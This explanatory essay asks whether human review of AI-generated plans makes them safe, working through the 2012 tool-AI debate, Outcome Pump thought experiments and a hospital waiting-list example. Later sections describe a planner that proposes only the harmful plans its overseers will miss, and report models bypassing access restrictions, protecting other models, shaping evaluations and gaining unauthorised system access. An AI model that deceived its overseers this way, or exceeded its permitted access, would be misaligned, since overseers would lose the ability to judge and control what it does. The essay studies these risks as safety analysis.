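# Does Human Selection Make Strongly Optimized AI Plans Safe?

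## Proposing, choosing and carrying out a plan

In some proposals for keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe, an AI system searches for plans, and people read them, choose one or none, and carry out the chosen plan themselves. Writers on AI safety have called such a system a "tool AI" or a "planning oracle". The whole arrangement, including the people, is a search-and-select design. Its supporters value it because the AI never acts, so a person decides on every action taken. Its critics reply that the search has already shaped the plan by the time people choose, and that the plan can contain harmful steps no matter who chooses it. The dispute goes back at least to 2012. By 2026 software companies were selling products that show the user a plan and wait for approval.

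### Plans, objectives and searches

A plan is a sequence of steps meant to bring about a stated result. Some steps may be conditional, such as sending two surgical teams from the next city to a hospital if its queue has not shortened by March. The plan generator is the AI system that produces the plans, and the selector is the person or group that chooses among them.

A plan generator ranks plans by a measure called its objective, which usually leaves out some of what people care about. For example, software that ranks driving routes by travel time does not account for how frightening the road is. Search is any process that goes through possible plans and keeps those that score well. It does not require wants or intentions, so a short program that tries ten thousand staff rotas and keeps the one with the least overtime is searching.

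A search's optimization strength is how far it reaches into the rare, high-scoring plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a way to measure it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). If a share *p* of all the possibilities would have done at least as well as the search's result, its strength is log₂(1/*p*) bits. Hitting the second-best of eight outcomes gives *p* = 2/8, or 2 bits, and a one-in-a-million result gives about 20 bits. Yudkowsky applied the same idea to plans by asking how improbably good a plan's expected results are compared with the whole space of plans.

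Comparing a plan with all possible plans is a problem because nearly every random string of steps is gibberish, so any sensible plan scores highly. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count of possibilities with a default probability distribution, so that *p* becomes the chance of doing as well by default. For plans, a natural default is the range of plans that competent people would write, weighted by how likely they are to write each one. This is one example of a base distribution. If an experienced official would match the AI's plan once in a thousand drafts, the AI's search has a strength of about 10 bits relative to that official.

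Nobody can calculate such figures for most real problems, as Yudkowsky conceded. The measure also uses only the order of the outcomes, so a plan that narrowly beats its rivals gets as many bits as one that beats them by a wide margin. It is still a useful way to describe how unusual a plan is. It is always relative to an objective, so two plans of equal strength can differ in everything the objective leaves out.

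### The ministry's two plans

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI for a plan to halve hospital waiting times. Officials define the objective as the average time that patients now on the waiting lists have waited. The AI returns several long plans, two of which matter here.

The list-cleaning plan extends operating hours and moves routine scans to the evening. Its nineteenth step is to update the waiting lists. Hospitals text every patient who has waited more than a year and close the file of anyone who does not reply within two weeks. On a list of 100 patients, where 80 have waited 10 weeks and 20 have waited 60, the average wait is 20 weeks. If none of the 20 replies, the average for the remaining patients is 10 weeks, and the ministry has met its target without treating anybody. What happens to those 20 people is a side effect, meaning a consequence of the plan that its objective does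 not measure.

The step would look ordinary to a health official, because hospitals do clean up their waiting lists, mostly for good reasons. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) covers cases that leave the English waiting list without being reported as completed. Statisticians infer their number by adding a month's new cases to the opening total, subtracting the completed cases, and comparing the result with the total at the end of the month. Such removals have made up 14% of all removals since 2021. Where hospitals recorded a reason in 2025, 49% of the patients had started treatment, 23% had left after a decision not to treat, and 11% had missed their first appointment. Other removals only delete duplicates.

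Unreported removals are large, though, compared with the changes in the waiting list that make headlines. Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (2025) puts them at 244,578 a month on average over two years, while the list fell by 29,814 between April and May 2025. A rise of about an eighth in removals would produce a fall of that size with no extra treatment, and an outsider would struggle to tell that this had happened. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026), which oversees official statistics in the United Kingdom, found that the published figures do not yet clearly separate patients whom hospitals treated from those removed without treatment, or show whether removed patients later rejoin a list. People can also exploit this kind of gap without AI. The National Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* (2001) dealt with improper changes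 to the lists at nine English hospital trusts.

The central-control plan starts by setting up one national body with authority over every hospital's budget and records, before it does anything about waiting. This is sensible, because the body could use the records to see where the longest queues are and the budgets to move money towards them. But the same control would help just as much with closing hospitals, cutting spending, or keeping the body in charge after the queues have gone. This kind of control is an instrumental subgoal, which is an intermediate aim, such as gaining resources, that helps with the final aim and with many others.

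Writers on AI risk pay attention to instrumental subgoals because very different objectives can lead to the same ones, and because the resulting harm needs no malice. The economist Caplan (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's short version of this point. A machine devoted to making paperclips does not hate people, but they are made of atoms that it could use for paperclips. The hospital case is far milder and, unlike in the list-cleaning plan, nothing in it is hidden. The takeover is on the first page, and some ministers would welcome it.

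### Why leaving the choice to people looks safe

So far the ministry has only two documents, and nothing has happened to any patient. The plan generator cannot send a text message, close a file or move money between hospitals. That matters because an AI with the same objective and a login to the hospitals' systems might close the files before anybody had read step nineteen.

The ministry can also refuse or correct the plan before the damage occurs, when doing so takes only an afternoon's work. An official who dislikes step nineteen can strike it out, ask what would happen to the people who do not reply, request a different plan, or drop the whole idea. A minister who distrusts the national body can keep the evening scans and discard the rest.

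Human selection also keeps a person responsible for the plan. A named minister signs it, parliament can question that minister, and "the computer suggested it" is a poor defence. Knowing this gives the selector a reason to read the plan carefully. The arrangement is also familiar, because governments have long taken plans from consultants and civil servants whom they would never allow to carry them out unsupervised.

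Much of this reassurance is sound. The AI lacks access no matter what the plan contains. The ministry's power to refuse is a weaker safeguard, because it protects patients only from what the ministry notices and objects to. Experiments are needed to find out how much people notice in a long plan.

### The 2012 exchange over tool AI

The best-known early argument for search-and-select came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a charity where Yudkowsky and others worked on the risks of advanced AI. The institute expected a future AI to pursue some goal with overwhelming power, and concluded that people had to get the goal right beforehand. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Karnofsky objected that the institute had overlooked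 a simpler option.

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. The software considers many routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky wrote that the software has "no reason to try to 'trick' me", because it has no goal that a trick would serve.

The essay specifies the difference between an agent and a tool with two sets of instructions. An agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and then executes that action. A tool performs the same calculation but then gives the user a summary of the action, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky held that a tool would be "extraordinarily useful" and much safer than an agent, and that practically all existing software could already run in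 this way. He allowed that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

Both sets of instructions start with the same calculation, so removing the command to execute the winning plan changes what the machine does with the plan but not what the plan contains.

Yudkowsky replied within weeks in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). One of his points was that even route planners do not examine every route. They use shortcuts, so the answer depends on which routes the algorithm finds easily as well as on the objective. A problem as open-ended as running a health service has far more possible plans, and the shortcuts matter more.

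He also doubted that the summary would be simple to produce. The full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so somebody has to decide what goes into a readable version. In the comments below the reply, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that offers to free up computer storage and would do it by overwriting everyone's music collections. Its report might not mention the music. Every action has too many consequences for a useful report to list them all. Listing only the important ones requires a system that can identify what people find important, and building one is much of the problem that the tool was supposed to avoid. For the ministry, the equivalent is a summary that gives the new average wait and leaves out the closed files. Yudkowsky wrote that an instruction such as "just make suggestions" was "just more English"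 until somebody had turned it into a working design.

Karnofsky replied in the same comments with a procedure. Users would have the program compute a plan, print it by a fixed method, and answer questions about its effects. If the plan looked destructive, they would adjust the objective and run the program again; once a plan looked safe, they would carry it out by other means. They would automate more only after many good results. On readability, he noted that nobody could follow a dump of Google Maps' internal calculations, yet its designers had found a way to show drivers what they needed. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was too easy. He pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's film-recommendation contest, a blend of 107 algorithms whose suggestions would be much harder to explain.

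They did not settle it. The map analogy seems strongest where the objective already covers most of what the user cares about and the user notices mistakes quickly, as a driver does on meeting a closed road. But a patient whose file was closed without notice may take months to find out, and the ministry's own figures will have improved in the meantime.

### Plan approval in current software

Programmers now use a version of this arrangement daily. Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, has a "plan mode" in which the AI reads a project's files, runs commands to explore it, and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, edits stay blocked until the user approves, except in certain terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The user can accept the plan and let the work proceed, accept it but check each edit, send it back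 with comments, or rewrite it directly. According to Anthropic's training material, a log records the plan, its revisions and who accepted it, to show who is responsible. The data company Snowflake offers a similar mode, described in *Agent mode and Plan mode*, in which planning is read-only and the user can review the plan before the AI writes any code.

These products depart from Karnofsky's picture in one large way, since the AI carries out the plan itself after the user approves it. Plan approval is also optional. Snowflake's product starts work immediately by default, and current versions of Claude Code normally begin in a mode where a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews actions before they run. Yudkowsky predicted something like this in 2012, when he observed that most software never asks permission because getting human advice is more trouble than it is worth. For example,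 a car adjusts its fuel mix without input from the driver.

Where people do insist on choosing, the benefit of their choice still needs to be explained. Yudkowsky wrote in his reply that he had tried to work out exactly what is gained when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI, and had not made much progress. In the ministry's case, the question is which harms the officials' choice removes, and which remain in the plan, if they read the plans, choose one freely and carry it out with their own staff.

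## The argument that the danger lies in the plan

Critics of search-and-select designs hold that the officials' choice removes too little of the harm, and some write as though it removes none. They made their argument in parts, in essays and online debates from 2007 onwards. The combined argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Some tasks are so hard that only a strong search over real-world consequences finds plans that work.
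2. Most plans that succeed at such tasks gather resources, remove obstacles or damage things the objective omits.
3. That is a fact about plans and the world, so it holds whatever produced the plan.
4. People choosing among such plans cannot reliably tell which ones are harmful.
5. Nothing in people's carrying out the plan removes the harm in time.

So human selection does not make the plans safe.

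According to the first three premises, the officials receive a set of plans that would work, most of them harmful. The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone, because the officials might reject the harmful plans, or start on one and stop in time. The last two premises rule out those possibilities. Since the argument needs all five premises, a defender of search-and-select has to refute only one.

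### Why a hard task calls for a search

Yudkowsky defended a version of the first premise in September 2021, in a long written exchange with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than he was. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), moderated. Ngo brought up a planning AI that could output only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky answered that he could write one on the spot, with a line of code that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" Such a program is harmless but useless, much as "treat patients faster" would be useless to the ministry. People need an AI's help only with plans they cannot easily write themselves. Yudkowsky thought the danger came from that difficulty, because a system has to understand many complicated things about the world and steer through them to find such a plan,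 however short the final text.

It is less obvious why the system must search through consequences rather than follow a good recipe. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), addresses this question using examples from animal behavior. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 on a wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it outside while she inspects the burrow, and then comes back for it. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He got her to repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in.

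A fixed recipe fails at the first obstacle its maker did not foresee, whereas an animal or machine that can predict results can look for another way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map. In the ministry's case, "add evening scans" is a fixed recipe, and it achieves nothing in a hospital with no radiographers free in the evening.

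These examples show that searching by consequences can overcome more obstacles. They do not show that any particular task is impossible without it, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it was in 2021. When Ngo summarised him as holding that an AI capable of very difficult tasks "will need to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. His claim was about the first such AI that people manage to build, which he expected to work in whichever way was easiest to reach. The premise is easier to defend with "probably" instead of "only".

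### Harm without a mind

A plan can be harmful even if its planner is not, or if it has no planner at all. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates this with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time whenever a future fails to meet the user's condition. If the user requires heads and then flips a coin, the user will see heads because the device resets time after every tails.

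The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If an outcome would normally occur with probability *p*, and the device then resets with probability *r*, the outcome's new probability is proportional to *p*(1 − *r*). With a fair coin, a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails shifts the odds from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails, even though the device has no thoughts or preferences.

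In the essay, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their mother trapped inside. The user sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Both results satisfy the condition the user entered.

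Now give the health ministry an Outcome Pump instead of an AI. Officials set it to reset time unless the average wait on the lists has halved by the end of next year. Suppose that, left alone, the world offers three ways for this to happen:

- With a chance of 1 in 100, a records update closes the files of the patients who have waited longest.
- With a chance of 1 in 1,000, an epidemic doubles the number of people on the lists.
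- With a chance of 1 in 10,000, hospitals find the staff to treat everybody sooner.

The epidemic lowers the average wait because newly ill patients have not waited at all. If 100 of them join a list of 100 people who have waited 20 weeks on average, the average falls to 10 weeks.

The pump discards every future in which the average has not halved. The rest keep their old proportions of 100 to 10 to 1. The files close in 90% of these futures, and patients get faster treatment in fewer than 1%. If officials add a rule against closing files, the epidemic happens in 91% of the futures that remain. Each new rule removes one bad route, and its probability shifts to the remaining routes, mostly to the most likely one.

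The figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If hospitals could hire staff easily, faster treatment would be the main effect and the pump would be worth having. So the example gives much better support to the third premise, that harm can come from the condition and the world alone, than to the second, that most successful plans are harmful.

Yudkowsky also expected harm because people care about many things and a usable condition mentions few of them. The mother's distance from the building's centre leaves out her life, her health, her state of mind and the family dog. In a note added in 2024, he stressed that the essay is about how much information human values contain, and that he had not claimed an AI would fail to understand them. An AI could know that ministers care about the patients whose files were closed, but if its search ranks plans by the average wait, that knowledge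 does not affect the ranking.

Blind selection has also produced such surprises outside thought experiments. Some early biologists believed that if selection favoured small groups, individuals would evolve to breed less. Yudkowsky recounts that when experimenters imposed that kind of selection in the laboratory, cannibalism evolved, with immature females as the main victims. He thinks the biologists missed this possibility because they considered only solutions they would have used themselves.

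### What a person adds by reading the plan

The biologists failed to think of a bad solution, which is different from failing to recognise one when reading it. An official who would never have invented the file-closing step might still object on reading it. Nobody could do this with the Outcome Pump, because it delivers a result with no document to read. A machine that prints plans is a closer match for search-and-select, and Yudkowsky described something like it in 2021.

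He asked Ngo to picture a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, as a broken, mindless time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. If building tiny machines that kill the programmers would produce more paperclips, that is true whether or not anything has thought of it. "The danger is in the territory itself", he wrote, meaning in the world rather than in anyone's beliefs about it.

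Ngo asked what would happen if the system only wrote its plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select those plans, and why it should matter that the output passes through people before reaching the world. If an AI designed microscopic machines in the form of DNA sequences, he saw no obvious difference in safety between the AI sending a sequence straight to a laboratory and its operators reading the sequence and retyping it into an email.

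His example shows that having a person carry out a step does not by itself make a plan safe, because a person retyping DNA letters has no idea what they will do. But an official who reads "close the file of anyone who does not reply" understands the step, or can find out what it means. Any safety must come from that understanding and from the power to refuse, so the argument depends on the fourth premise, about what people can tell.

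The time machine also selects documents by what happens after people read them, which an ordinary search may not do. A page that fools the officials therefore survives as easily as one that convinces them. A program that scores plans as if somebody had already agreed to carry them out does not select for persuasion in this way.

Soares made the argument without time machines. His slogan was "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition", where consequentialism means steering towards a result. He imagined a plan that would bring wealth and acclaim to almost anyone who used it to found a technology company. To work that reliably, the plan must include ways to overcome whatever obstacles arise, such as methods for finding and exploiting competitors' psychological weaknesses. Soares found such a plan frightening regardless of its source, but only if it really worked, since many supposed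 master plans would fail.

The same reasoning applies to the fifth premise, about carrying the plan out. The ministry's central-control plan would need a way to deal with hospitals that refuse to hand over their budgets. If the plan works, officials who follow it faithfully will overcome that resistance, even where it is justified. Soares extended this reasoning to an AI and a group of people who revise the plan together as events unfold. In his view, this process is still a plan in the relevant sense, insofar as it works.

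But the people in that loop can also change its goal. Officials who discover in March that patients are losing their places can decide that they no longer want to reduce the average wait if it means doing that. Soares himself pointed out that the theory does not specify which outcome a powerful plan is directed toward. Whether officials can redirect such a plan depends on how early the harm shows and whether they can undo it.

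The Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button for this purpose, but the button fails because the pump strongly disfavours any future in which the user presses it. The pump is therefore unlikely to do anything the user regrets in time to react, but it also favours futures in which the user cannot press the button. In the story, a burning beam flattens the user as they reach for it. The same setting in the ministry's pump would favour futures in which no official ever learns about the closed files. A ministry that reads a finished plan is better placed, because its veto comes after the search, and the search has not already selected against the use of that veto.

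### The oracle that lists cures for cancer

Another version of the argument focuses on the set of possible plans. Raymond Arnold's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) is a lightly fictionalised dialogue with John Wentworth, who also writes on AI safety. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans near the top acquire resources, because resources help with nearly everything, and most of these plans do so in ways that are bad for people. Wentworth thinks this is because effective resource-gathering takes little space to describe, while human values take a great deal, so few resource-gathering plans will happen to respect those values. He points out that so far he has described only the list, without mentioning an AI.

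In one scenario, somebody builds an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and takes great care to make it honest and easy to interpret. An optimistic researcher asks it for a cure and promises to inspect every plan and discard the unfriendly ones. Arnold replies that the researcher may be unable to tell which plans are unfriendly, and that even a very careful reader will have to get through many plans before reaching a good one. Wentworth thinks there are so many possible plans, and good ones are so rare, that the hard part is finding a good plan in the first place. He suspects that people instead picture an oracle producing 100 plans, of which perhaps half are reasonable.

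Some invented numbers show how the two replies combine. Suppose that one effective plan in a million is harmless, and that the researcher wrongly approves only 1% of the harmful ones. After reading a million plans, the researcher will have approved the harmless one along with about 10,000 harmful ones. A reader who made no mistakes would avoid the harmful ones, but at an hour per plan the reading would take roughly 500 working years. If half of the plans were harmless, the same researcher would approve 100 harmless plans for every harmful one.

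So a great deal depends on how rare good plans are, which depends on where the oracle gets its plans. Wentworth considers all possible plans, but no real system samples from them evenly. Arnold considers training the oracle to produce only plans that seem reasonable, but cannot say whether this would help, since it might just as easily produce plans whose harms are hidden.

Ngo replied in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" in Arnold's text with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form for each task. It fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing anything, but Ngo was willing to grant that it holds for taking over the galaxy. He guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in pure mathematics. He wanted a reason to think that it holds for curing cancer.

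Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the outside world. Ngo reasonably asked why the danger should then begin at that level of difficulty, and not at half or ten times that level. Wentworth's reasoning explains why a strong enough search over the whole world would find bad plans, but the ministry cannot use it to judge whether its own problem is hard enough to need such a search.

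In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, the supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the inspection problem in a harder setting, where researchers ask AI systems to solve the alignment problem (how to give an AI goals that people would endorse). They think it extremely unlikely that researchers could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, or honest solutions from traps. Their evidence is the field's record with human proposals. They do not believe the field has learned to recognise good plans even when nobody is trying to deceive anybody and readers have years to think.

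They also warn against rejecting proposals until one appears to have no flaws. Developers can keep asking for new proposals until the proposals are too complicated for them to find any flaws, but this does not remove the flaws. The procedure resembles the Outcome Pump, with each rejection acting as a reset. If the ministry rejects three plans that close patients' files and then approves a fourth in which it sees no problem, its approval does not show whether the fourth plan has no side effects or just ones that are harder to find. However, officials have an advantage over alignment researchers because they can try the fourth plan in one hospital for a month and telephone the patients.

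### Not safe enough, or no safer at all

The conclusion that human selection "does not make the plans safe" has two readings. On the strong reading, selection adds no safety, so the ministry might as well let the AI act. On the weak reading, selection adds some safety but not enough to rely on.

A little arithmetic separates them. Suppose that 90 of 100 workable plans are harmful and 10 are harmless, and that officials approve every harmless plan and one in five of the harmful ones. They end up with 10 harmless plans and 18 harmful ones. The chance that an approved plan is harmful has dropped from 90% to 64%, which is a real improvement and a terrible basis for running hospitals. In general:

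odds of harm after approval = odds of harm before × (share of harmful plans approved ÷ share of harmless plans approved)

The strong conclusion is true only if that last ratio is 1 or more, meaning that officials approve harmful plans at least as often as harmless ones. The five premises do not establish this, because people who cannot *reliably* spot harmful plans may still spot many of them. The premises therefore support only the weak conclusion.

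Yudkowsky sometimes seems to make the strong version of the argument, though his more careful statements are weaker. He wrote "No wish is safe" about the Outcome Pump, and his question about retyped DNA sequences suggests that people make no difference. But when Soares remarked during the 2021 debate that some readers would see a difference between describing a plan that would work and executing it, Yudkowsky agreed that the difference was real. He added that a system that describes such plans is only one line of code away from one that executes them. He also allowed that a planner built to solve purely hypothetical problems would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", if anybody could build one. That concession is about the problems the planner works on, not about human review of its plans.

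Wentworth and Arnold assert the weak conclusion. They doubt that inspection would work and expect it to be laborious, but they never call it worthless. Soares claims that a powerful plan is frightening no matter where it comes from, which is compatible with either conclusion because it describes the plan before anyone has reviewed it. The 2025 supplement comes closest to the strong conclusion, though only for alignment research. Even there, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers might be lucky enough to read the AI's reasoning and see the AI working out which parts of its plan they are least likely to understand.

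That last possibility is a different kind of danger. The time machine of 2021 gains nothing from its outputs, and Wentworth's example is only a list of cures. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had shifted much of their argument to the system that writes the plan. *The Road to Wanting* is about "wantlike" behaviour. They use the term for steering towards a destination and adjusting when something gets in the way, and they find a trace of it even in a thermostat. In their alignment example, an AI offers its developers flawed plans that harm them and benefit itself. An argument about such traps needs a premise about the planner's goals, which the argument about plans alone was meant to avoid.

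## Harm from the search and harm from the planner's own goals

The same 20 patients would lose their places under the list-cleaning plan whether a simple search program, a hostile AI or a civil servant had written it. The argument's third premise, that the harm does not depend on a plan's source, is right to that extent. But the premise does not cover the planner's influence on which of the many workable plans reaches the ministry, or any damage an AI may do while it is still working on the plan.

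In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways a tool AI could go wrong. Its solution might meet the user's criterion in a way nobody intended, or the software might do something harmful while searching for a solution. Contributors to AI safety forums have added another danger. For example, if people ask an AI to design microscopic robots, the document it prints might look like a robot design but really be a booby trap.

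That makes three sources of harm:

- An omission is a harmful side effect. It can come from a pure search, which ranks plans by a given objective and has no aim concerning what people do with them.
- A trap is a harmful step that a planner with its own goals puts into a proposal to serve those goals. Such a planner chooses what to propose partly for the effect the proposal will have on the world.
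- Search-time harm happens while the AI is looking for a plan, before anybody has one to read.

### A radio and a falling tower

Omissions are well documented in searches that have no goals of their own. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described one in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). Their program evolved electronic circuits by trying many ways of connecting transistors on a board, keeping the arrangements that scored best, varying them at random and trying again. The score rewarded a steady oscillating signal. Engineers normally build an oscillator with a capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, but the board had none. One successful circuit turned out to be a radio. The board's metal tracks acted as an aerial, picking up a signal from a computer elsewhere in the laboratory, and the transistors amplified it.

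The circuit met its objective in that room, but would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers. Nobody had hidden this from the researchers, but a wiring diagram would not have revealed it, because the computer supplying the signal was not part of the circuit. Hospital plans can have the same fault. If evening scans shortened the queue at one hospital only because a neighbouring hospital had lent it four radiographers, a plan to copy the scheme everywhere could still look sound to a reader.

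*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. It compares many of the results to tales in which a genie grants a wish too literally. In one story, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by how fast they moved over the ground. He hoped for legs, or perhaps a snake-like wriggle, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because the top of a tall body moves quickly as it falls. Letting each creature settle before measuring its speed fixed the problem.

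Anyone who watches the tower fall can see what went wrong, but someone had to investigate the radio to find out. Human selection works well on omissions whose effects are as easy to see as the tower's. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes such results seem more predictable than they were. Officials who have just read about the closed files may feel that they would have seen the problem coming, though none of them thought to rule it out when they wrote the objective. The 32 stories also don't show how common such results are, because they are a "greatest hits" collection chosen from 90 submissions.

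Wentworth has suggested a more worrying omission, in which people ask an AI to design a fusion power plant, receive a good design, and never ask whether it also makes nuclear weapons easier to build. The harm comes from that omission, not from a trick in the design, and every engineer who checks the design may correctly conclude that it works.

Karnofsky's procedure of questioning the program about its plan would help here, provided that somebody thinks of the right question. If an official asks the ministry's plan generator what happens to patients who ignore the text message, the generator may give a wrong answer, but as a pure search it has no goal of its own that hiding the answer would serve.

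### A planner that knows what its readers miss

A trap requires more of the AI, which has to favour some outcome, predict how people will read its proposal, and write the proposal accordingly. When an AI can do all this, the officials' skill at spotting harm protects them much less.

In the earlier calculation, officials reading 100 workable plans caught the harm in 72 of them and missed it in 18. If they instead receive one of the 100 chosen at random by a search, there is a 72% chance that they reject it. If they approve it, there is a 64% chance that it is harmful.

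Suppose the search is replaced by a planner that has the goal of getting a harmful plan carried out and can predict which 18 the officials will miss. It never proposes the other 82, which they would have caught. The officials read as carefully as before, but they approve everything the planner sends, and all of it is harmful. If the planner's predictions are right only half the time, the officials block half of its proposals. That is a real benefit, but every plan they approve is still harmful.

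A real search would return its highest-scoring plan instead of a random one, and high-scoring plans may be harder to judge. But as long as the score does not depend on what the officials notice, the search does not choose plans because they would miss the flaws. So the officials' record with one plan generator may be a poor guide to how well they would judge plans from another. The third premise is misleading because who wrote a plan affects how far an approval can be trusted, even though it does not change the plan's effects.

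There is some evidence that current AI systems can pursue their own aims through people. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. Its 2026 case studies include models protecting another model, shaping an evaluation and steering a human coworker. The last is the closest to a trap, because the model achieves its aim through someone else's actions. In earlier tests, Anthropic found models taking harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and it has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. These results make traps a reasonable concern, but they don't measure how likely a health ministry is to receive one.

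Something very like a trap can also arise without any goals. Lehman and colleagues collected a story from Charles Ofria, who was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever an organism mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. This seemed to work at first, but then the population's copying speed began to rise again. The surviving organisms did not copy at all in response to the test environment's inputs, but copied quickly everywhere else.

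Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the ordinary ones. The next organisms to spread used their speed-up only at random times, so some of them passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards. These programs had no representation of Ofria. They spread because his test removed the fast organisms it could detect and left the rest to multiply.

A developer could make the same mistake by training a plan generator on human approval. If raters reward some plans because they have missed the harm in them, training will favour whatever makes harm easy to miss. This can happen without any wish to deceive. So even if the ministry knows that its plan generator has no wants, it also needs to know whether approval played any part in selecting the plans or the system that writes them. Some designs try to keep approval out of that selection.

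### Damage before there is a plan

Bostrom also worried about the search itself. Sophisticated search software might have to plan its own work, including which possibilities to explore first, which data to gather and how to use its computing power. He thought the software would then start to look less like a tool and more like an agent.

The forum discussion of microscopic robots describes the steps in more detail. If the design needs new insights, the AI has to choose what to read, follow side questions, and notice when it is getting nowhere. It might decide to learn more about the chemistry of boron, which it could do harmlessly by rereading an article or harmfully by seizing more computers to study the subject. People would be safe from this danger if the AI stuck to harmless methods, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a powerful AI would.

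Suppose the ministry's plan generator needs figures that one hospital has not published, and it uses a password found in a shared folder to open the hospital's patient records. The resulting plan could be excellent, but officials could read all of it without learning about the break-in, and rejecting the plan would not undo the break-in.

AI systems have already done comparable things on a small scale. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites and servers. In some, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic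 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed earlier in the year. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the first of those disclosures, in July. Several models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The models seemed focused on their assigned task and not on goals of their own, so an AI can cause harm during the search without setting a trap for anyone.

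These models were working as agents, with access to tools that let them act, and their task was not just to write a plan. Karnofsky's tool would have had no such access. But the distinction is less clear in current products, because a coding assistant in plan mode runs commands before the user has approved anything, and each command is an action even if it is only meant to gather information.

The company chose the obvious remedy, which is to limit access. But a planner with no live data may write worse plans. The ministry could reduce that loss by collecting the hospital figures itself and giving the AI a copy. It would have to do this before the search starts, because choosing among the finished plans can't prevent harm done during the search.

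### Ngo's hypothetical planner

In the 2021 debate, Ngo tried to describe a planner that would do the useful work without any stake in the result. He began with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. It recognises objects without selecting its answers for their consequences, and Ngo suggested that a planning system might choose plans in a similar way. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was asking for "nonwet water", because any working plan steers towards an outcome.

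Ngo then drew a finer distinction, between a plan that steers towards a result and a system that is trying to achieve one. Suppose a system takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan that would achieve the goal in that situation. If nobody is in that situation, the plan still steers towards a result, in the sense that it would work if somebody there followed it. But the system that wrote it is not trying to achieve anything in the situation it is actually in.

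The ministry could use such a system by describing an imaginary country with long hospital queues. A planner whose goals are limited to the exercise has no reason to try to influence the real officials who read its answer.

Yudkowsky allowed that such a planner might be somewhat safer, but doubted that training would produce one. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, yet it did not produce animals that explicitly try to maximise their number of descendants. Similarly, developers could reward a system for solving hypothetical problems and get one that also has other goals. He also warned that an output that would kill or corrupt its readers in the hypothetical situation might do the same to real readers.

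He also replied that somebody could give the planner the real world as its hypothetical situation. The planner would then be the dangerous system Ngo had hoped to avoid, even though nothing inside it had changed.

The ministry would have to take that step, because it needs a plan for its own hospitals. The result depends partly on how it describes the problem. If the ministry specifies that the hospitals will follow any plan, the planner has no need to persuade the officials. If it includes the officials in the description and requires their approval, persuading them becomes part of the task, and a good planner will do it well. In both cases the plan can still close patients' files. Ngo's distinction concerns traps and does not address omissions.

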